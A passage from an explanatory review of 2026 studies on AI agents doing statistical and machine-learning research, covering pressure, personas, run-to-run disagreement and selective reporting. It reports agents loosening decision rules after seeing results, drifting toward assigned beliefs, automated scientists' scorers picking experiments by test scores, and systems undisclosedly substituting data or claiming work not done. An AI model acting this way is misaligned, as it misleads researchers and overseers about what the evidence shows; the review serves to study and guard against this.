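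Claude Code's written conclusions help explain this. Ten of the 20 neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only 2 of the 20 confirmatory ones did. In at least six confirmatory runs, Claude Code wrote a rule into the plan and then did not quote it in its conclusion. Strict rules requiring a minimum number of significant outcomes also became rarer, falling from 6 plans to 2. The decision rule seems to have had less influence at several stages, rather than simply being left out.

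In three confirmatory runs, Claude Code openly loosened its criterion. In one, it introduced a new rule after the results were in and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. The 18 estimates came from overlapping data, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. In another run, the planned main test was not significant, and Claude Code used a looser count of results instead. In the third, it accepted a p-value of 0.10 as good enough.

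Codex, by contrast, never loosened the significance threshold, but 5 of its confirmatory runs used a rule that accepted support from either of two immigration measures, compared with 1 neutral run. Such a rule gives the hypothesis two chances to be supported. If the two estimates were independent and the true effects were zero, it would raise the chance of a false verdict of support from 2.5% to 4.9%. Codex's verdicts still changed little, so a finding about how one agent handles pressure may not apply to another.

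Human researchers can also reach conclusions that don't match their estimates. In the original immigration project, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. But nobody gave those teams a confirmatory instruction, so the project provides no human comparison for Claude Code's shift from 10% to 90%.

The task's design may explain why the pressure affected the verdict. The agents had to include all six policy outcomes, report failed models and submit their estimates in a table, which made it hard to drop unfavourable results. The verdict, by contrast, was a single choice with a free-form justification. In the employment trial, the agent could lead with any one finding, and selection occurred in the choice of analysis. Pressure plausibly affects whichever part of the task the instructions leave open, but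 no experiment has directly varied which part that is.

### Pressure on the wording alone

Balani and Panda tested whether pressure changes how a language model describes statistical results, using 480 responses from one model. The model received a summary of the results but no raw data, so it could not search for better results, and pressure could affect only its description. Each summary showed a real effect, a *confounded* result (an apparent effect that another variable explained), a convincing null result from an adequate sample, or an inconclusive null result from a sample too small to settle the question.

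Each prompt asked for a neutral, strictly honest or brutally critical reading, or for the strongest positive case. A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation. It judged separately whether the factual claim was wrong and whether only the tone had shifted.

When the data showed a convincing null result, asking for a positive case changed the tone of 90% of responses but did not change the factual claim in any of them. Most sounded more favourable than the evidence, but a reader checking only for errors would have passed them all. The judge found that only 5 of all 480 responses made a result look more positive than the data supported.

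That last number is hard to reconcile with the 90% unless the judge applied a much stricter standard when it looked for false optimism. The judge also often marked the same response as both factually wrong and shifted only in tone, even though a tone-only shift by definition leaves the main conclusion correct. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large contrasts between conditions.

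The brutally critical prompt led the model to misjudge a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none of 30 under the neutral prompt. The model cast doubt on the numbers, without denying them, by citing the sample size or the suspicious similarity of the effects across tasks. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, since the summaries were synthetic. Even so, a user who wants to dismiss a result can get the model's help, so pressure can hide real effects as well as create false ones.

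Under pressure, the model sometimes erred in the opposite direction from the one the user wanted. When asked for the strongest positive case from the inconclusive null result, it misdescribed the evidence in all 30 responses, mostly by calling the result a credible null when the study was too small to tell whether there was an effect. Balani and Panda write that factual errors were concentrated in this condition and in the critical reading of the real effect, but their results also show errors in 70% of critical readings of the inconclusive null.

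None of the 120 responses about the confounded result contained a factual error. The effect's failed check was explicit in the summary, which made the result hard to read as positive. The critical prompt also pushed towards the correct answer in this case, so it did not test resistance to pressure.

### Is this sycophancy?

A common explanation for this behaviour is *sycophancy*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define as responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They link it to chatbot training, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer, training rewards agreement. Users who hope for an effect might similarly prefer reports that find one.

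Sycophancy is common in other settings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. But Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers apply the term inconsistently, to agreeing with false claims, excessive praise and withholding corrective feedback. Evidence of one sycophantic behaviour is therefore weak evidence of another, such as choosing a regression that gives the user the answer they want.

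The experiments on data analysis do not isolate sycophancy either. The confirmatory instruction specified what Claude Code should select, so its verdicts could reflect obedience. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest instruction following, a preference for a coherent story and the handling of ambiguous evidence as possible causes, and they warn against reading the results as deliberate deception. The confirmatory instruction also conflicted with the general task rules, which prohibited the agents from tuning their results. Codex may simply have given those rules more weight.

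The persona experiment is even less informative about sycophancy, because it assigned a belief to the agent and none to the user. An agent can play a role badly and still flatter its users, so the persona's small effect offers little reassurance.

The refusals that Asher and colleagues observed also count against the simplest version of the explanation, that agents merely follow the user's wishes. Such agents should comply most readily when the user states those wishes openly, but these agents complied less readily, which suggests that training against misconduct competes with any tendency to please. In the employment trial, agents selected significant results even though the user had expressed no preference for a particular effect. They may have learned to do so from published papers, which usually lead with significant findings, but none of these experiments tests that idea.

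A cleaner test would keep the data and task the same and vary only what the user appears to believe. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this kind of design for ordinary conversation. They presented the same content to three models as a question, a statement, a belief or a conviction, and varied whether the wording was "I believe" or "the user believes". In a version for data analysis, users would say they hoped for a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, without telling the agent what to select. If the agent's estimates or verdicts followed the user's hopes in each direction, sycophancy would be a much stronger explanation.

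Such a test would measure what *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) calls integrity, which an agent needs to reach the same conclusion whatever answer the user wants. The paper distinguishes this from intelligence, which an agent needs to choose sound methods. Many benchmarks score accuracy under neutral prompts, which measures only intelligence.

A model can also mislead a user without being explicitly asked to agree. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to find a hidden rule behind number sequences with an AI agent's help. An unmodified model made people less likely to find the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic. People who instead saw examples drawn without bias from the true rule found it five times as often.

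## How much does the conclusion depend on the choice of agent, persona or run?

Even with a neutral prompt, a user who wants a particular answer can run the agent several times and keep the report they like. Suppose that 30% of an agent's runs on the job-training data conclude that the course works. The chance that none of five runs supports the course is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so a user who hopes for a benefit has an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable report. A user who hopes for a report that doesn't support the course is almost certain to get one, because all five runs would support it only 0.2% of the time.

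Getting a rarer verdict takes more runs, but not many more. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral instruction. At that rate, five runs give a 41% chance of at least one supporting verdict, and twenty give 88%.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, which is reasonable if each run starts afresh and the 30% is the rate for this particular dataset, but not if it is an average over many datasets. For example, if an agent supported the hypothesis in 60% of runs on half the datasets and in none on the other half, the average would still be 30%, but five runs on a randomly chosen dataset would produce at least one favourable report only 49% of the time.

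Each run can be conducted honestly, and a reader cannot tell from any single run log that the user picked among several. Even the user may not think of this as selection. A user who keeps rerunning the agent until a report seems right needs 3.3 runs on average if 30% of runs are favourable. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a cost of $1.68 per run, so the average total is less than $6.

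The room for selective analysis depends on how often runs disagree. Several experiments from 2026 measured this disagreement by giving the same dataset to many agents, as earlier projects had done with human teams.

### Five thousand runs on three questions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents three questions in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The first, taken from the referee project, was whether darker-skinned football players get more red cards. The second was whether AI assistance slowed programmers down in a randomised trial, and the third was whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views closer to the ideological label they choose. For each question, every agent received the same data, hypothesis and estimand. For the referee question, the estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. Giving every agent the same estimand largely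 answers the criticism by Engzell and others that teams in the human projects disagreed because they were estimating different things.

The experiment paired each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models) with each of five personas. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for support, either within conventional practice or through open p-hacking. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full transcript of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no proper measure of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

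On all three datasets, runs that passed still often reached opposite verdicts on the same task. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, and the agents differed in how many control variables they used, which regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years. That list is probably incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their categories, and that at least one such decision changed a conclusion.

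The persona mattered most when it told the agent to search. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the p-hacking persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming trial. It is unclear from the main text whether those figures include rejected runs, and the gap was smaller among runs that passed. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Support rates also differed between models given the same persona, substantially on the referee and programming questions and less on the television question.

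The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three personas that did not ask for support, compared with 53% and 57% under the two that did. It therefore caught much of the deliberate searching, but the remaining gap between personas is hard to interpret because the runs that passed were the most restrained. For one Qwen model, only 16% of runs with the p-hacking persona passed. An instruction to search may affect an agent's behaviour more than the filtered results show.

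An auditor mostly increases the number of runs that someone who selects among them needs to get a favourable report. If it rejects half of all runs and 30% of those that pass are favourable, the user needs eleven runs instead of five for an 83% chance of at least one favourable report that passes.

A detailed specification can remove much of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. The test covered only one team, and other published specifications may leave more choices open.

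### Agents with opposed beliefs

Miao and colleagues found that giving an agent a belief can change its results substantially, even without an instruction to search for support. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposed personas, each a short paragraph ending with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They ran twenty agents per persona, all Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, seeing the results of each round, and then chose one of its 100 models to report. A reviewer built on a different company's model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reports, and the results below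 use only those.

On all four questions, the agents reported effects that leaned towards their assigned belief. For immigration, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020, a gap of two percentage points in how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. Among 42 human teams in the immigration project, the gap between camps was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

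That percentage compares two differences between averages. It does not mean that the agents reproduced 72% of the variation among human analysts, much of which lies within each camp. The human figure is also an unreliable benchmark, because it comes from the data behind Borjas and Breznau's disputed finding about ideology. The agents' gap does not depend on that dispute, because Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs and kept everything else the same.

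The agents were much more divided than the human teams in their z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 count as significant. The average z-statistics of the two camps differed by 5.7 among agents and by 0.6 among humans, so a reader who looks mainly at significance would see a much sharper conflict in the agents' reports.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008, and the agents' choices must have produced what remained.

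In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when it picked the model to report. In the immigration data, models that used the stock of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that a model used flows were about twice as high for agents with the pro-immigration persona.

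In one pair of runs, both agents began with a simple regression that showed a slightly negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. Either response would look normal in a methods section. Across all the models the agents fitted, that adjustment made a positive result somewhat less likely, so the pro-immigration agent was not simply choosing a step known to help its side. An agent can drift towards its assigned belief just by questioning unwelcome results for longer than welcome ones.

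These findings seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose anti-immigration persona barely moved the average estimate on data from the same survey programme. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first and submitted all their estimates, while Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit 100 models, see the results as they came in and report one. The near-zero gap in the first round fits this explanation, because a belief can have little effect until there are many results to choose from. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with OpenAI's Codex, and also when they fixed the estimand in advance, so neither the choice of Claude nor a vague question accounts for the difference.

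The two studies are still only roughly comparable. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one persona with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed personas, which should roughly double the contrast. Nobody has yet given the same personas to agents with and without the ten rounds of searching.

### Which decisions divide the agents

Two finance studies looked at disagreement among analysts without assigning them beliefs. Both build on the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, or #fincap, in which 164 human teams analysed 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. The teams tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market, such as its efficiency, had not changed over time.

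In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same hypotheses and instructions to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The trades were confidential, so the model received only a description of the data. It wrote code, which the researchers ran on their computers, and revised the code if it crashed or left results missing. The model had almost no opportunity to adjust its analysis to the estimates, so differences between runs reflect its usual choices more than any search for a result.

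The agent's estimates varied much less than the human teams'. For the hypotheses that required the most judgement, the two sets were also centred on different values. The main cause was the choice of statistical model. To measure change over time, the agent usually fitted a straight line to the raw values, while human teams were more evenly split between this and averaging the relative change from one period to the next. The agent also rarely used daily data and rarely dropped outliers, settlement weeks or the minutes around opening and closing. A comparison with only the best-rated human work gave similar results. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors" but take no position on whether the agent or the humans chose better.

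Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used a different dataset, ten years of trades and price quotes for a large American index fund (about 7 billion rows). They gave six questions about the market to 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6), and each agent could see the data and its own results. The table shows the median estimate of the yearly change, the spread of the middle half of the estimates, and the decision that explained most of the variation.

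| Question | Median change per year | Width of middle half (percentage points) | Most important decision | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (what is left of the spread after prices move) | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
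| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. The fund's price rose over the decade, so the dollar value of trading grew even though the number of shares traded fell. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Agents within each group agreed almost exactly, and a user could publish either result without any error in the analysis. Of the 150 agents, 60 used shares. If nearly all the rest used dollars, five reports picked at random would include both results about 91% of the time.

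For market efficiency, the agents' choice of measure depended largely on the model. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each return predicts the next. All the Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. A researcher who switches from Sonnet to Opus for better code may therefore change the measure without noticing. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, those that took its absolute value got a median change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign got −0.6%.

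The two finance studies identify different main causes because they make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared an agent with humans, who often used relative changes where the agent fitted trends. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study fitted trends, so that choice could not explain differences among them, and the choice of what to measure had the largest effect on several questions. Gao and Xiao caution that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged the agents to fit trends. Both studies suggest that agents explore fewer options than human researchers.

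Agreement between runs can therefore be misleading. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for trading volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points. The runs agreed because the agents share a default. Someone who ran Codex five times would usually get five similar answers and might conclude that the fall in volume was robust, even though it still depends on counting shares.

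A single report doesn't show this uncertainty either, because its standard error covers only chance variation in the data and assumes that the analysis was the right one. Across the six questions, the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times a typical agent's standard error, and for four of the questions it was more than three times as large.

Gao and Xiao also tested whether agents could settle their disagreements. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged, although 42% of the agents changed their measure in response. Showing the agents the five best-rated reports had a much larger effect, typically cutting the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up with the same measure. But much of this was copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted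 shares switched to dollars. If an argument for one measure had persuaded the agents, most of the switches should have gone in one direction.

Copying can also make agreement between runs weaker evidence. In trial runs without strict separation, agents found and copied each other's files. Ten matching reports from agents that shared a folder may provide little more information than one report would.

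### How long findings about one model last

The many-analyst studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, and none of them used the four models from the employment trial. We don't know whether Claude Opus 5.5 chooses variance ratios as often as Opus 4.6 did. This lag is common in research on language models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records of such research and found that the newest model tested was typically about nine months old at publication, and that a newer family had usually replaced it by then. The sample was not random, so the nine-month figure may not apply to the whole field. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which covers 62 models and about 108,000 papers, found that scientists' use of each model is rising and fading faster than before.

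A finding can become outdated because newer models behave differently, or impossible to check because the old model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that about ten weeks after one study's measurements, 10 of the 15 models it named were no longer available on the service used to run them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) identified 70 papers that used Claude 3 Opus, nine of which were published after Anthropic had retired the model.

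*The Moving Target* (2026) argues that researchers should attach a trust score to one dated version of a model and measure it again when the next version appears. The numbers in this section also come from particular models and prompts, so a new release could change the 66-point effect of a persona or the 87% preference for autocorrelation.

Some patterns may last longer. Huang and colleagues found that three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, chose broadly the same analyses as GPT-5.2, so analytic choices can persist across several releases. The split over trading volume should also recur wherever a question doesn't specify the measure, because the data support both answers. The 83% chance of finding a favourable report among five depends only on how often runs disagree, whichever model produces them.

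A model's retirement matters more for checking a particular result. A reader who suspects that someone picked one report out of many could run the same agent a hundred times with the published prompt and see how often it reaches the reported verdict. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts, which would make this check possible, but only while the model is available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company can replicate work on a closed model once the company withdraws the model. With an open model such as Qwen3, anyone who has kept a copy can still run the check, although differences in hardware and software can alter the model's behaviour.

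## What does selective reporting look like in automated machine-learning research?

The agents in the previous sections analysed data about people or markets and reported an estimate with a p-value. An agent doing machine-learning research usually reports a score instead. It designs a way to train a model, runs it, and compares the model's score on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test problems) with the score of an existing method, the *baseline*. Often nobody calculates a p-value, so selection inflates the score itself rather than raising a false-positive rate above 5%.

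The agent can still try its method on several benchmarks, score it with different metrics, compare it with a strong or a weak baseline, and report any of the variants it built. It can also run the same variant again and get a different score, because training involves chance. A number called the *random seed* fixes the chance elements, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples.

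### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose an agent builds ten variants of a method, and all ten would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test set of 1,600 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point, so the best of the ten will score about 81.5% on average by chance alone. The agent can measure that variant correctly and report it honestly, but on new questions its accuracy will fall back to 80%.

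Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the general formula for the expected best score among *k* equally good variants. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is the true score plus *c* times the standard error, where *c* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the result for a standard error of one point.

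| Variants tried | Points by which the best score overstates the truth | Chance that the best variant beats an equally good baseline run once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If ten variants and one baseline are all equally good, each has the same chance of scoring highest, so the baseline comes first one time in eleven. The best variant therefore beats the baseline 91% of the time, even though the method has no advantage. If the baseline also gets ten tries, this falls to 50%, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same number of tries.

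The variants are usually tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together and doesn't affect which one scores best. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the best of ten variants scores about 1.1 points above its true accuracy instead of 1.5.

Variants also differ in real quality, which is why searching is worthwhile. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, and each measurement again has an independent standard error of one point, the winner of ten scores about 2.2 points above the average variant. About half of that lead is real, so the search has found a better method, but the winning score exaggerates the improvement.

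The standard defence against selective reporting in machine learning is to fit models on training data, choose among them on validation data, and use separate test data once, to score the final choice. Collecting new test data often costs much less than running a second job-training trial, and repeating a run with a new seed takes only computing time.

### How large the effect is in practice

Some gains found by agents disappear when researchers repeat the experiment. In *Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 worked on improving methods for federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent tried up to 100 candidates per task on eleven tasks. The researchers then reran the selected candidate and the baseline with five seeds each. The gains held up on nine tasks. On a breast-cancer task, the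 agent had found one very good run, but the same configuration fell back towards the baseline in the reruns.

Some of the surviving gains were also less novel than they looked. An ordinary script that tuned the existing settings with the same number of trials matched several of the agent's improvements. Compared with an untuned baseline, those improvements would have seemed to come from the agent's new ideas.

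The choice of random seed can reverse a comparison. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a method for improving a model through majority voting on its own answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points on one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points on two others. An agent that ran all three seeds and reported only the best one would present the method as a success. *SERA* (2026), which trained coding agents under 78 conditions with three seeds each, also found cases where the seed determined which method looked best. It recommends scepticism towards improvements below 2–3% from only three seeds.

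One response is to measure this noise before the search starts. The framework in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds, then credits the agent's best result only if it beats the baseline on new seeds by a large enough margin. This screens out results that come from lucky training runs, but a method's score can still depend on which questions happen to be in the test.

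Selection can also exaggerate the value of an idea when the winning program is sound. Ning and colleagues had agents write several programs for each of a set of ideas, such as a way of filtering out uninformative variables. They selected an idea and its best program on development data, then used separate data to compare that program with new implementations of the same idea. With a tightly limited agent, the selected program improved on the baseline by 0.48 points, but the new implementations improved on it by only about 0.10. With a freer agent, the improvements were 0.80 points for the selected program and 0.35 for the new implementations. A few tasks produced most of this gap, and the typical task showed almost none. Still, papers usually claim that an idea works, even though the improvement may come mostly from one good program.

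Some evidence also suggests that ordinary searching does little harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets, guided by a validation score. They then compressed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set, so most of the gains must have been real.

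The experiment's validation sets probably helped, because they held at least 5,000 examples, which keeps the standard error of an accuracy score below about 0.7 percentage points. The prompt probably helped too, because it told agents to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

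### Tests of two automated scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select results when they control a whole project. Both systems were released in 2025 and call language models to plan a study, write and run the code, and draft a paper. The tests mostly used each system's default models, but Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as The AI Scientist v2's coding model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was being withdrawn. The models tested were therefore several generations behind those in the employment trial.

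Luo and colleagues invented a task to rule out memorised answers. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers controlled the difficulty and the errors in the data, so they could set up a separate opportunity for each kind of misconduct.

**Benchmarks.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and invented best-known scores that were higher for easier datasets. Choosing favourable benchmarks can make a method with no real advantage look consistently better. If a new method is no better than the baseline on any of 20 benchmarks, and each measured difference has an independent standard error of one point, the four most favourable results show an average gain of about 1.3 points. The new method also beats the baseline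 on all four more than 99% of the time.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 clearly chose datasets to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when it saw the best-known scores and 18% when it did not. But it chose before running any experiments, so it could not have based the choice on its own results. Easy datasets make the final accuracy look impressive, but their high existing scores are also harder to beat.

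**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Luo and colleagues tested for it by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no such use in 20 runs of each system. In four runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, but it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself.

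Leakage is common in human research too. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed 294 papers in 17 fields and found that complex models lost their apparent advantage over classical ones after corrections for leakage.

**Metrics.** The researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. A system that reports selectively would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The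 AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own. This reporting is careless, but it shows no preference for the higher score, although ten runs per condition could be too few to detect a modest preference.

**Selection after seeing test results.** Both systems failed here by letting test results influence which experiment they chose. Each pipeline has an internal scorer, a language-model step that judges finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best on training and validation data was also the best on test data. They then reversed the test scores, changed nothing else, and asked the scorer to choose again. A scorer that ignored test results would make the same choices both times.

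| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. In the reversed condition, the experiment in the last row also has the highest test score. A researcher should look for a bug when a model does badly on its training data and best on the test data, yet the scorer in The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment about half the time.

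### Selection without intent

These scorers can bias a paper even if no model in the pipeline is trying to mislead anyone. The system first writes code that trains a model and prints its training, validation and test scores. The scorer then receives the plan, the code and these results, and picks the most promising experiment. In Agent Laboratory, it rates each experiment from 0 to 1, while in The AI Scientist v2, it compares a set of experiments at once. The system improves the chosen experiment, repeats the process, and later writes the paper.

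Each step roughly follows its instructions, but the system has used the test data to choose the result they are supposed to check. A few lines of code that kept the experiment with the highest test score would cause the same bias. Asking the writing model to be honest would not fix it, because the model can describe the chosen experiment accurately and still report a biased result. The developers would have to hide test scores from the scorer. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a newer benchmark for research agents, does this by keeping the test set away from the searching agent and giving the final scoring to a separate agent.

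Luo and colleagues showed that the scorers respond to test results, but did not measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. The inflation may be small in their task. With 10,000 test examples and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the best-scoring of five equally good experiments would overstate its accuracy by about half a point. With 100 test examples, the overstatement would be nearly five points.

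### Fabricated results need a different remedy

Press coverage of this work often mentioned fabrication and selective reporting together. A *Science* report excerpted by Library Learning Space (2026) described the systems as making up data and "p-hacking", by which it meant running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. A selectively reported result comes from a real experiment chosen for its score, while a fabricated one does not come from the experiment that the paper describes.

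Substituting a dataset belongs with fabrication, at least when the paper conceals it. Agent Laboratory also substituted a dataset once, and the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. The resulting paper did not disclose the change. Undark (2026) reports that both systems sometimes seemed to state that they had used the original data when they had not. The accuracy may have been calculated correctly, but on different data.

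Later agents still have this problem, to very different degrees. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, then compared every paper with its code and output files.

| Agent | Paper contradicts its own code or results | Experiments too limited for the claim | Planned work missing or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
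| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

The second column of figures includes papers that used a single seed or one small dataset where the claim needed more. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they cited newer ones. This makes a new method look better, though the agents may have found the older baselines easier to run. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many good and bad runs the agents left out, so the table provides little evidence about selection. The same is true of *Into the Unknown* (2026), whose agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Inc. Russia reports that it found integrity defects in about 114 of 135 papers, mostly claims of work the agents had not done.

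Rerunning a paper's code usually exposes a fabricated number, because the output will not match the paper, but it does not expose selective reporting. If the paper reports the best of 100 runs, repeating that run with the same seed and data will give the same score. To detect the selection, a reader needs a record of the other 99 runs or a new test with fresh seeds and data.

A tool that works well against fabrication can miss selective reporting entirely. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a later project in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Such a ledger makes it hard to invent a score, but it would reveal selective reporting only if it also listed the scores the agents left out.

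### The developers' reply

Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory and helped lead the ledger project, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously", as quoted in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. He added that current systems come with many disclaimers that human oversight is essential at every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of The AI Scientist v2, said that its developers do not advocate publishing its output as is.

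This is a fair objection to using the tests to judge supervised research, because Luo and colleagues ran the systems without a human who might have questioned a perfect score on noisy data. The disclaimers also give users notice that they are responsible.

But oversight requires the user to see what happened. Shah said that the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing" to find, and a supervisor who reads only the finished paper has little chance of catching it. An automated auditor in the same study did about as well as guessing when given only the paper. A supervisor would also need to read the logs and code, which uses up some of the time that automation saves. The scorer's access to test results is also built into the software, and a disclaimer doesn't remove it, but the developers could remove it for every user at once.

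## Can a plan registered in advance bind an agent?

Developers of automated machine-learning systems can hide test scores from the software that picks experiments. A statistical study often has only one dataset, so researchers try instead to settle the analysis before anyone sees the results. They write a *pre-analysis plan*, a dated document that fixes the hypotheses, specifications and decision rule. They can also *preregister* the study by depositing a description of it with a public registry that records the date and keeps the original version.

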